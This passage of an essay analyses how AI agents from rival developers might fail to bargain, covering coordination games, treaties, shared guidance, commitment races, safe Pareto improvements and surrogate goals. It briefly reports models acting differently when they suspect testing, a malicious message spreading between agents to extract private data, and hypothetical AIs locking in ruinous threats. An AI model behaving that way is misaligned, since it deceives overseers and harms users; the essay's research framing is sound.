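
At p = 0.5, both rules are worth 2.5 to both developers, so they face a pure coordination problem that either can settle by proposing a rule. At p = 0.8, the first developer values A at 2.8 and B at 2.2, and the second values them the other way round, so they disagree again. But each developer gains only 0.6 from getting its preferred rule, compared with 1 for agents that already know their customers.

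Choosing a rule at p = 0.5 amounts to tossing a coin. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) formally models the veil of uncertainty in a similar way, using strategies in which players act on a shared signal. But developers can toss a coin even after they know who serves the hotels. They need the veil only if one of them would then refuse the coin toss or ignore the result.

A developer that expects to win without a rule might well refuse to agree to one. If it thinks its agents would get their preferred day 80% of the time, it values having no rule at up to 2.8, minus what it would lose in the struggle. Both developers may expect to win, although they can't both be right. According to *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, the parties to a lawsuit often fail to settle when both are optimistic about winning in court.

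### Experiments with people

Laboratory experiments show that people can agree on a principle before they know how it will affect them. In *Choosing Justice* (1992), Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked groups of five to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income before any member knew what they would earn. About 78% of the 81 groups chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Only one chose Rawls's principle of making the lowest income as high as possible. The experiments were designed to find out which principle people choose, and they don't measure how much not knowing their future earnings helped the groups agree.

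*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews an experiment that is closer to that question. Pairs of people played the two sides in a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew the other had too. They then bargained for up to half an hour. Delay cost both of them money, and a judge's award applied if they failed to settle.

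When the players learned their roles before reading the case, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned them afterward. Everyone knew their role by the time they bargained, so the delay must have helped by letting them form a view of the case before they had a side. Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the impasses to selective reading, in which people give more weight to the evidence that helps them.

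Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that negotiators in a simulated labour dispute, where failing to settle led to a costly strike, judged fairness in their own favour. In a two-stage experiment, Dezsoe and Loewenstein (2019) found that pairs whose earlier dealings had left one partner richer were more likely to reach an impasse. This suggests that developers would find it harder to agree on a fair rule once one of them had pulled ahead.

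People who already know their roles can also agree more easily if they first list the weaknesses in their own case. In another experiment from the same research, this cut impasses from 35% to 4%. Developers who have missed the best moment to agree could try something similar. It is less clear whether this would work for companies with lawyers and shareholders, since the players had only a few dollars at stake.

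### What developers already know

Some companies that build AI agents know more about their prospects than others do. A developer with more computing power, more customers or a better model can already guess that it will often be the stronger party, so its p may be nearer 0.8 than 0.5. It may also know which markets it is strong in. If most of its customers are already hotels, it knows which delivery rule it wants.

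A clear lead can make it easier to agree on something, because a developer that visibly commits first gets the rule it prefers, even if everyone knows who will be stronger. Torges thinks a close race is more dangerous because each developer may lock in its design before seeing the others'.

Some developers also supply agents to both sides. A company that sells agents to both restaurants and hotels would get 3 on some orders and 2 on others under either rule, so it has little reason to care which rule applies. Oran Young makes this point about acid rain, arguing that a treaty was easier to devise in Europe than in North America because West Germany was both a major polluter and a major victim. Developers of general-purpose models may be in this position more often than developers of specialised agents.

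Agreement is harder when each side knows something the other doesn't. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models two states that each know how much they would lose without an agreement but can only guess the other's losses. Each holds out partly to show that it can bear the losses, and the state with more to lose gives way first. For Oran Young, uncertainty prevents such delays, but his negotiators are all ignorant of the same facts. An AI lab with an unreleased model is in the situation Fearon describes, because it knows how well the model bargains and its rivals don't.

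An expected shift in power can also undermine agreement. The political scientist Tingley points out that a party that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later. The party that expects to fall behind may then prefer a costly fight now, especially if it cares a lot about the future. A lagging developer might therefore reject a rule that looks fair today because it doubts the leader will keep to it.

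### Why a lasting rule is harder to agree on

International relations scholars had mostly thought that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish cheating later. Fearon agrees that this helps states keep an agreement but argues that it makes choosing one harder. If a deal will last for decades, better terms bring decades of extra gains, so each side has more reason to hold out for them.

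He models the choice as a war of attrition, much like the committee version of the delivery game. In equilibrium each side is indifferent between giving way now and waiting a little longer, so each gives way at a constant average rate. With the delivery payoffs in Fearon's formula, the average wait in years, if neither side gives way at the start, is

(2p − 1) / (2r(3 − p))

where r is the rate per year at which the developers discount future gains. A low r means that they care a lot about the future or expect the rule to last. The table gives the first developer's values for each rule and the average wait for two discount rates:

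| p | Rule A | Rule B | Wait when r is 10% | Wait when r is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | None | None |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 5 months | 2 years 1 month |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1 year 4 months | 6 years 10 months |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 years 6 months | 12 years 6 months |

The exact waits shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because Fearon's game has other equilibria in which one side is likely to give way at once, and because the formula allows only two deals. Real negotiators can usually offer compromises, such as alternating between the two days. Even then, a side with secret knowledge may delay agreement to prove that it needs a better offer.

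In the table, the effect of a rule's duration depends on what the developers know about their future positions. If they know nothing, even a permanent rule gives neither of them a reason to hold out, but if they have even a slight idea, a longer-lasting rule delays agreement. At p = 0.6 and a discount rate of 2%, they take almost as long to agree as developers who discount at 10% and know exactly who will serve the hotels.

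Fearon finds that states also agree sooner when the gains from an agreement will last only a short time. Developers could therefore make a rule easier to agree on by giving it an expiry date, but they would then have to renegotiate it when they know much more about who is stronger. A longer rule would keep the terms they agreed on before they knew this in force for more time.

Trade talks fit Fearon's argument. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only shortly before the US negotiators' authority from Congress expired. In talks over the following decades, negotiators let several deadlines pass while the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon thinks governments bargained so hard because they expected the result to bind them, but he acknowledges that he has no systematic test, since governments'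 patience is hard to measure.

### Treaties made in the dark

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is probably the closest historical match to the developers' position. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to claim territory on the Moon. They signed it two and a half years before anyone landed there, when neither could be sure of arriving first. But the treaty left unclear whether a company may own what it mines in space. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, though the United States, Russia and China never joined it. In 2015, the United States passed a law letting its companies own the resources they extract in space.

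The Antarctic Treaty is a similar case. In 1959, when nobody knew what minerals might lie under the ice, twelve countries agreed to keep the continent for peaceful purposes and set aside the territorial claims that seven of them had made. *Diplomatic culture and institutional design* credits the treaty's success over almost 60 years partly to promoting activities that nobody objected to, such as science.

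The Arctic is a useful comparison because governments there already knew what they had to lose. Oran Young's lecture *The Arctic in World Affairs* (1989) describes nuclear submarines under the ice, American oilfields that supplied more than 20% of the country's crude oil, and Siberian fields that supplied over 60% of Soviet oil and gas. The region had no equivalent of the Antarctic Treaty, and Young doubted that its governments would demilitarise it in the same way. However, the Arctic also has undisputed national territory and millions of residents, so we can't attribute the difference to uncertainty alone. The stakes in Antarctica may have looked small rather than uncertain, whereas developers of AI agents expect large stakes.

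Uncertainty did not make agreement quick either. *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zürn 1994) counts Antarctica among the cases that took two decades or more from when the issue arose to a final agreement. Uncertainty is also not necessary for agreement. The paper concludes that in some successful negotiations the parties explored the options together without knowing the possible payoffs, as Oran Young describes, while in others they saw the options clearly and still reached a deal.

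The deep seabed is the least encouraging case. Governments spent nine years negotiating the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, which included rules for mining the ocean floor. Nobody knew whether mining would ever be profitable, but governments did know which countries had the technology. The rules would have required mining companies to transfer technology to an international enterprise, and the United States refused to sign. Most other industrial countries held back until a 1994 agreement rewrote the mining provisions in their favour. Shared uncertainty about the minerals' value didn't help governments agree when they could already tell who would be on each side.

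### After the veil lifts

A party that accepts a rule before knowing its position may later regret it. Under rule A, the developer that ends up serving hotels gets 2 per order instead of the 2.5 it expected. It won't break the rule alone in a given week, because a mismatched order earns it nothing, but it can threaten to stop cooperating unless the others agree to new terms. Fearon treats such renegotiation as a common form of international bargaining and cites trade wars as an example.

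Developers are more likely to regret an agreement if they were optimistic when they signed it. If both developers think they have an 80% chance of serving the restaurants, both value rule A at 2.8 and sign it immediately. Their expectations add up to 5.6, but an order is worth only 5 to them together, so at least one of them will get less than it expected.

Rawls argued that the parties behind his veil of ignorance should choose only principles they could still honour if they turned out to be the worst off. Unlike his imaginary parties, governments can walk away. ICAS's *Soft Consensus, Hard Stalemates* recounts how Russia has opposed some new restrictions in Antarctica, which need everyone's consent, as a threat to its future access to resources. The original treaty survives, but it is harder to add to now that countries have clearer interests.

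A rule chosen in ignorance may also be bad for everybody. Suppose a Wednesday order, on the van's existing route, would be worth 4 to each company. Developers choosing only between the earlier and the later day would miss this option, and each company would lose 1.5 per order on average. Oran Young accepts that negotiators who don't know the possible deals may miss gains like these, and Torges is willing to give them up to avoid a catastrophe.

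This kind of mistake should also be easier to correct, because both companies gain by moving to Wednesday. Moving from rule A to rule B would cost the restaurant 1 per order, so its developer would resist even if rule A had been picked by chance.

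## What could AI developers agree on before deployment, and would they?

Torges's case for early agreement between developers starts with training, and ignorance about who will be stronger is a later step. A system that fails to reach deals in training usually earns lower rewards, so it learns to cooperate with the kinds of partner it practises with. When two companies train their systems separately, neither system has practised with anything like the other.

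Torges compares this to people who grew up in different societies. In the ultimatum game, average offers by Western university students are usually 42% to 48% of the money. Joseph Henrich and colleagues found in 2005 that average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies find that players cooperate less with people from other cultures than with people from their own, but this is weak evidence, since the players may just distrust strangers.

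Separately trained systems can also differ in their priors, meaning what they believe before they see any evidence. Suppose the wholesaler's agent threatens to drop the restaurant unless it pays more. Finding another supplier would cost the restaurant 100 and the higher price would cost it 30, so its agent should give in if it thinks the threat is more than 30% likely to be genuine. The restaurant's agent met mostly bluffs in training and puts the chance at 20%. The wholesaler's agent trained with partners who took threats seriously, so it expects the restaurant to give in. The restaurant refuses, the wholesaler carries out the threat, and both lose. Neither belief was unreasonable, and under current training methods such beliefs may depend on accidents like the random numbers a network starts from.

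Torges doubts that later, more capable systems will solve this problem. He points to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both governments thought nuclear war would be a catastrophe and still came close to one, and argues that a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could have done the same. Training may set a system's idea of a fair deal before the system is able to reconsider it. If two agents disagree about which bargaining rule to use, choosing a rule is itself a bargaining problem, because each rule favours one side.

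Two capable agents might escape this regress by working out together what a reasonable rule would look like. Torges accepts that they could, but objects that nothing guarantees training will produce agents inclined to do so. A single developer could also avoid breakdowns by building an agent that accepts any efficient offer, but other agents would exploit it and customers wouldn't want it.

### Compatible systems or one joint system

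Developers who want to prevent these breakdowns can make their separate systems compatible or build one system together. A single system that ordered for both the restaurant and the hotel would have no other system to bargain with. Torges tends to prefer building a joint system from an impartial point of view, especially in a close race, because it also ends the race and is harder to back out of.

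A joint system is also harder to arrange. The developers would have to agree on how it weighs their different aims and who owns how much of it, and then keep working as one organisation after having been rivals. Governments and companies have pooled projects before, but usually for money or expertise. Britain joined the American atomic bomb programme because it couldn't build a bomb alone, and cost seems to have been the main reason for sharing Concorde. Torges knows of no case in which rivals merged to solve a coordination problem, whereas they often write standards for that purpose. The closest example is OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-minded project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead.

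### What they could agree on

Developers can agree on what goes into training, on tests of the trained model, or on a separate procedure that their agents call. They can't simply compare bargaining policies, because a trained model's policy may be only implicit.

The lightest option is for developers to test their systems against one another. Torges suggests tournaments between labs, either during training or before release. Each lab could connect its agent to an isolated test environment without handing over the model, and every participant would see the cross-play scores. Tournaments held before release only reveal incompatibility, but during training the rewards also push each agent towards conventions that work with the others.

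Companies already run large trials with their own models. In one described in August 2026, Anthropic gave 45 Claude agents a shared forum and the same prompt, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. Such a trial can show whether teamwork helps, but not whether Claude can work with a rival's agent. Joint tests between companies would also be useful for security. Researchers at Microsoft found that a single malicious message could pass from agent to agent, extracting private data at each step, which testing each agent alone would not have revealed. But good scores in joint tests wouldn't guarantee that an agent could work with agents that weren't included, and some models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

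Developers could also agree on common written guidance for bargaining. Torges proposes shared instructions for the people who approve or reject an agent's moves in training, or shared guidelines for the agents themselves. Companies can already train models on such text. Anthropic uses its constitution, a long description of how it wants Claude to behave, to generate example conversations and rank possible responses for training, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026). Rivals could each use the same bargaining guidance in their own training without revealing how that training works.

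Outsiders could then test for compliance. *SpecEval* (2025) uses one model to judge whether another follows a developer's published behaviour document, and also tests models against other companies' documents. The same method would work for a shared bargaining page. A harder problem is that the same words can produce different behaviour in different models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave, and OpenAI acknowledged in it that they did not yet fully do so. Shared guidance may also rank below a company's other rules. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says its narrower guidelines should never conflict with the constitution. If every company ranked the shared page below its own rules in this way, two agents could both follow it in ordinary cases but depart from it in different hard cases.

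A common procedure for disputes would require more. Torges mentions collaborative game specification, in which each agent reports its view of the dispute, an agreed method merges the reports, and an agreed rule picks the outcome. In the wholesaler's case, one agent might report a 20% chance that such a threat is genuine and the other 60%. If the method averages the reports, both agents use 40%. Refusing then has an expected cost of 40, so the restaurant accepts the price rise of 30 and keeps its supplier.

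Both agents could call the procedure as a separate program, so developers would only have to train them to use it and accept the result. Anyone with the log could recompute the outcome. But the wholesaler's agent gains by reporting 90% instead of 60%, so the developers would also need rules on evidence. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* argues that AI agents will need ways to resolve conflicts, as shipping does.

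The most demanding option is a shared measure of joint welfare, a formula that combines both sides' gains into one number for the agents to maximise. Suppose a Monday delivery saves the restaurant 7 and the hotel 1, while a Thursday delivery saves each of them 3. Adding the gains favours Monday, by 8 to 6, but multiplying them favours Thursday, by 9 to 7. Agents that use the same formula will agree, provided they also agree on the numbers. If the formula adds the gains, the hotel's agent could get a Thursday delivery by falsely claiming that it would save the hotel 6.

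Developers could reward agents in training for raising a joint score for both sides of a deal, but a restaurant owner pays for an agent that looks after the restaurant. Each developer would be tempted to give its own customers a little extra weight, and rivals can't detect that bias from a single deal. They would have to run many test cases in which a small bias changes the agent's choice, or inspect one another's training. Torges proposes that developers also agree on how to identify and punish departures from the agreement.

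### Would developers sign?

Such an agreement is largely self-enforcing, because a developer that breaks it alone mostly hurts its own customers. Torges therefore expects enforcement to cost little, though he notes that a company may balk at the cost of implementing the agreement or lose interest under new leadership. The argument is weaker for a joint welfare measure than for a delivery day, because a developer whose agent names the wrong day loses the order, while one whose agent quietly overstates its customer's savings may get a better deal.

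The agreement is harder to reach, especially in a close race, where neither developer sees the other's design before settling on its own. Torges suggests that tools for inspecting a rival's system could help by letting one developer see the other's commitment before choosing.

Repeated releases give developers a chance to correct a mismatch but also a reason to hold out. Suppose the restaurant's developer has built Monday into its agents and there will be n releases. If the hotel's developer insists on Thursday for the first release, it loses 2. The other side then gives way with probability q, in which case the hotel's developer gains an extra 1 in each of the remaining n − 1 releases. Holding out is worthwhile if q(n − 1) is greater than 2. With three releases, it never is. With five, the other side must be more than 50% likely to give way, and with twelve, more than about 18%. The restaurant's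 developer can do a similar calculation, so both may hold out for several releases.

Outside help could make agreement easier. Torges suggests that standards bodies such as IEEE and ISO could structure the talks and have developers negotiate several issues together, so that a developer that concedes on delivery days gets its preferred rule on something else. Researchers could also propose solutions that stand out as natural choices.

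Competition law limits what rivals may agree to. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) notes that price fixing, bid rigging and dividing up markets are typically illegal, and a bargaining rule can come close to fixing a price. Suppose a salmon order costs the wholesaler $200 to supply and is worth $300 to the restaurant. If every developer trained its agents to split the difference, the order would always cost $250. The developers would in effect have set the price of salmon and stopped competing over whose agent bargains best. A regulator might accept this because fewer deals would fail, but developers could hardly count on it. Torges leaves open how antitrust law limits his proposal.

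A shared test environment is probably safer legally, since each company's agent can still ask for any terms, though rivals would have to be careful about what the results reveal about unreleased products. Publishing guidance for anyone to copy may be safer still. Anthropic has released its constitution for free reuse, and OpenAI has done the same with the Model Spec and also published its test prompts (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*). A rival could adopt a published page on bargaining and test its models against it without signing anything. Publishing the guidance wouldn't protect companies that had privately agreed to copy each other.

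### Compatibility without an agreement

Developers may end up with compatible systems without any of them thinking about the problem. One way is trial and error after release, but this would prevent a catastrophe only if the failures came while the stakes were low and the compatibility carried over to much more powerful successors.

Similar training could also produce similar agents, but Torges warns that even identical procedures can lead to incompatible rules because of random differences at the start of training, as in the fairness experiments by Stastny and colleagues. He thinks agents could still end up bargaining in similar ways, with many developers buying the same bargaining module from an outside supplier because it performs best.

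Later entrants may adapt to whoever came first. Torges suggests that requiring new systems to be tested against existing ones in an isolated environment would encourage this. For example, every new purchasing agent would have to work with the one that already orders on Mondays. However, the first developer would then get 3 on each order and a later one serving hotels would get 2, so the requirement might make developers race to deploy first.

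### Where matters stand in late 2026

Among the companies' published documents, Anthropic's has unusually direct guidance on other parties' agents. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) consider a case in which Claude negotiates for one person with an AI agent that represents someone else. They say Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing its interests. It should be courteous to other agents that are courteous, need not follow their instructions, and may treat them with suspicion if they turn out to be adversarial. This guidance would stop the restaurant's agent from lying about its cold store, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should accept Thursday.

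Askell and colleagues generally prefer to develop good judgement in Claude rather than give it strict rules. They accept that this makes its behaviour less predictable, but predictability is what an agent from another company needs most. They also accept that firm rules make sense where a lack of commitments would give others a reason to manipulate the model, which seems to be the case in bargaining. They expect to add more detailed guidance on work involving several AI systems.

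OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how a model should handle conflicting instructions from OpenAI, developers and users (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). These rules help the restaurant's agent decide whether to obey the owner or the firm that built the ordering software, but they don't apply to the hotel, which isn't giving the agent instructions. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct centred on human control, which it intends to use from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). IT Brief UK reports that Microsoft's revised internal standard puts more emphasis on agent identities, tool permissions and monitoring what agents do. A company needs these controls to keep track of its own agents, but they don't give two companies a common way to divide a saving.

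The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, a think tank, held a workshop of 40 experts in Paris in 2026 and then published a memo on governing systems of many agents. As the foundation summarises it in *New Memo* (September 2026), the memo covers five areas:

- standard IDs for agents and registries of models
- tests of how agents behave with other systems
- continuous monitoring and automatic containment
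- incident reporting
- incentives such as liability, insurance and procurement standards

None of these is a rule for bargaining, and the foundation says the field still needs shared terminology. But several of them would help developers who wanted such a rule. People could use an agent's ID to find out whose agent broke a promise, and hotels could refuse to buy agents that had failed a joint test. The proposed tests would also check for conflict between agents.

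Governments and standards bodies are paying attention too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework, prepared for the Australian government, on agents that work across organisational boundaries. A member of the European committee that writes AI standards spoke at a September seminar on the Paris work, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026).

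### Why some would rather wait

Sceptics can reasonably argue that it is too early for a binding agreement. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's document "at best a second draft" and thinks it is obviously too soon to make it hard to amend. Askell and colleagues expect parts of it to look misguided later. An agreement between five companies would be harder to change than a constitution Anthropic can revise whenever it likes, because enough of the companies would have to consent. This is a strong objection to training a shared welfare formula into models, but a much weaker one to tournaments, which developers can redesign every few months and which would supply some of the missing evidence.

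Early agreements may also benefit the companies that write them. If the largest developers chose Monday together, a newcomer selling agents to hotels would have to accept it or lose most of its possible partners. Letting anyone copy the rule for free wouldn't help, because the newcomer's customers would still get 2 while the incumbents' customers got 3. A joint system would concentrate power further, since customers who disliked its terms would have no other agent to hire. Developers could limit the advantage by giving newcomers and customers a vote on the rules, though more voters would slow the talks.

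## Which commitments are risky to make early?

When developers negotiate a common rule, each can see what the others are signing. A developer can also bind its own agent without asking anyone, for example by training it never to accept a Thursday delivery. As in the delivery game, the developer wins the dispute if it commits first, but both companies lose the discount if the hotel's developer has already trained its agent never to accept a Monday delivery.

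### The race to commit first

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this can push both sides into committing too soon. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, since the other can then only swerve or crash. Both drivers therefore want to do this first, and a driver who stops to think may be too late. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

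*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk) describes two AIs that want the same resource. Each can hand the negotiation to a successor that will always demand 60% of the resource. Because verifying what the other has done takes time, both may lock in this demand before seeing that the other has done the same.

Some invented payoffs show why a careful agent might still take this risk. Suppose the resource is worth 100 and a conflict leaves each side with 10:

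| | B locks in 60% | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **A locks in 60%** | 10, 10 | 60, 40 |
| **A stays flexible** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

If A thinks there is a 20% chance that B has already locked in, locking in is worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 to A, and staying flexible is worth 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 = 48. So A locks in. If B reasons the same way, B locks in too, and each gets 10.

An agent gains by locking in a demand for 60% only if the chance that the other side has already done so is below 25%. A greedier demand makes the race to commit first worse. A flexible agent would accept 11% rather than fight and get 10%, so a first mover could demand 89%. If both sides are considering that demand, each gains by locking it in unless it is at least 97.5% sure that the other already has.

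DiGiovanni doubts that two AIs can avoid conflict just by each promising to withdraw its demand if it clashes with the other's. An AI known to back down invites high demands from the other, so it may prefer a commitment with no exceptions.

The problem can also arise without greed. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Both are standard formulas for a fair deal. The AIs meet years later and go to war, although each only wanted to defend a reasonable share.

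Kokotajlo argues that even clever AIs may fail to foresee this problem, because they face pressure to commit early, before they have thought the matter through. AIs may also be more likely than people to carry out ruinous threats. People rarely do, but they usually have reputations to protect and can't bind themselves for life on a whim, whereas an AI might bind itself by altering its code. Kokotajlo holds these claims tentatively and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

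A race also requires commitments that the other side believes. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that opaque, independently trained AIs may understand one another even less well than people do. The remedies it considers include a much more capable arbitrator that checks promises, and chains of trust, in which two AIs deal through a third that both trust. Better verification would make peaceful agreements more stable, but it would also make threats more effective.

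### Before and after the programs are known

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) separates the decisions an agent has to make early from those that can wait. In the model, two agents, Alice and Bob, want the same resource, and each eventually commits to a program, a procedure for deciding how to bargain. The model divides time at T, the first moment when each agent knows which program the other has committed to.

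After T, the programs bargain. Each outputs its demands and its outside option, which is what it will do if the talks fail, from walking away to starting a conflict. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. If they are incompatible, as when Alice demands 50% and Bob has locked in 70%, both follow their outside options. A program's output can depend on the other program, as in the program games described earlier. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would accept, and otherwise insist on at least half.

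Before time T, an agent can commit to some limits on its future program, open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare, such as by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit. The limits may be partial. An agent might bind itself early on how it will decide, by resolving to follow a certain decision theory or handing its bargaining to a successor, and leave open what it will demand until it knows more.

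Closing a communication channel can protect an agent from another's early commitment. Bob gains from locking in 60% only if Alice hears of it and settles for 40%. If he knows that she isn't listening, he has less reason to do it. Kokotajlo similarly remarks that being "first" in a commitment race has more to do with who learns about whom than with who acts earlier. But DiGiovanni warns that Bob might close his channel too, and then both would commit without knowing what the other had done.

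The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has private information. It also leaves out reputations and the choices of human developers, which matter a great deal for agents that trade fish every week. It does allow the agents to be wrong about each other, which seems right, since both AIs in the example above put the chance of a clash at 20% when a clash was certain.

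### Bargaining as before, with a cheaper failure

Safe Pareto improvements are meant to reduce the damage from such mistakes without settling who should get what. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert. If both countries demand it, their armies fight. Either country could send only its leader instead of its army, but neither disarms alone because an armed country would invade an unarmed one.

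In their solution, each parliament gives its commission new orders, on condition that the other parliament does the same. The commission must leave the army at home. It must also treat a clash between the two leaders as though it were a war, although the clash does no harm. Aliceland's payoff comes first:

| | Default, with armies | What the commissions go by | What the countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
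| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that they will make the same choices. Each country then gains 4 whenever there would have been a war and loses nothing otherwise. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, war breaks out one time in sixteen, and the new orders raise each country's average from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know these probabilities to see that the orders can't hurt them.

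The plan depends on the commissions pretending that a clash is harmful. If they treated it as harmless, both would always demand the desert, and each country would get 1. A country that had expected the other to back down would then get 1 instead of 2, so it would refuse the plan.

### Why the sides needn't agree on a fair split

Ordinary compromises often fail because the two sides disagree about what would happen without one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) give a version of Chicken in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. If one driver dares and the other swerves, the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. Both get 3 if both swerve and −9 if they crash. Tossing a coin over who swerves is worth 3 to each on average, but if both drivers expect to get 5 without the toss, both turn it down. Even a driver who expects to lose has a reason to claim otherwise.

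Their alternative is a token game, in which each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and both reveal their papers together. The players have committed beforehand to turn each pair of papers into a real outcome. In one example, an extra action raises the total available from 6 to 8, and the players can pay each other. Each payoff v then becomes 0.5v + 2.5:

| | Original game | Token game |
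|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Two players who each expect to get 5 can both accept this without discussing who deserves to win. Each still expects 5 and does better than before if that expectation proves wrong.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is something harmless that an agent treats as seriously as something it cares about, so that threats target the harmless thing instead. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

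In the previous section's example, the wholesaler's agent threatens to drop the restaurant unless it pays 30 more. Losing its supplier would cost the restaurant 100. Suppose that dropping the restaurant would cost the wholesaler 20 in lost business, and that the restaurant's agent gives in to such threats 70% of the time. The restaurant agent's developer now trains it to respond in exactly the same way if the wholesaler threatens to give 19 of its own money to charity, which would not harm the restaurant.

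| | Restaurant | Wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| The restaurant gives in | −30 | 30 |
| It refuses, and the wholesaler drops it | −100 | −20 |
| It refuses, and the wholesaler pays the charity | 0 | −19 |
| Average with the original threat | −51 | 15 |
| Average with the odd threat | −21 | 15.3 |

The wholesaler prefers the odd threat because it is just as likely to work and costs slightly less to carry out. The restaurant pays the higher price as often as before but never loses its supplier. DiGiovanni notes that the wholesaler may demand very slightly more, because a failed threat now costs it a little less.

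A developer could instead train the agent never to give in to threats. That might protect the restaurant at the wholesaler's expense, and two such agents could easily clash. As *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) points out, a surrogate goal doesn't harm the other party, and the developer doesn't have to work out how strong its bargaining position is.

The other party has to believe in the goal, and a wholesaler might well doubt that a purchasing agent dreads a gift to charity. The developer also needs to know roughly what the original threat would cost the wholesaler. If dropping the restaurant would really cost it only 10, the wholesaler will stick with the original threat. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* treats this kind of private information as a key obstacle.

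### Renegotiation programs

A renegotiation program keeps an agent's original bargaining strategy and adds a fallback. In an example from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024), two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their employers. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second. Slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both employers get 0.

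Each program first checks whether the other is also a renegotiation program. If so, it works out what the two original strategies would do against each other. If they would clash and both programs name the same better outcome, the programs choose that outcome. Otherwise each follows its original strategy. Suppose each assistant insists on its own employer's favourite slot and both programs name slot 3 as the fallback. The employers then get 1 each instead of 0. If one assistant would have yielded, the employers still get 3 and 1.

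Slot 3 is a safer fallback than a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, even though the toss is worth 2 to each employer on average. An assistant that yields gets its employer only 1, so it would stop yielding if insisting led to a coin toss. The other employer would then get 2 on average instead of 3, and would regret offering the fallback. Slot 3 gives the assistant's employer the same 1 as yielding, so the assistant gains nothing by insisting.

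The two programs may still name different fallbacks, which would bring back the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues deal with this by letting each program list the outcomes it would accept. The first might list slot 1 and everything that is no better than slot 1 for either employer. The second might do the same with slot 2. The best outcome on both lists is slot 3, which gives each employer 1, so the programs settle on it even though each insisted on its preferred slot.

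They prove that, under certain conditions, every party is willing to go at least this far, so no party ends up worse off than in its least favourite efficient deal. This guarantee is modest. If the AIs in the 60% example can divide their resource in any proportion, each one's least favourite efficient deal gives it nothing. The fallback then protects them only from outcomes worse than nothing, such as a war that destroys more than the resource is worth. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024), in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, give mutual annihilation as a case where this protection would matter.

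### When would each side take part?

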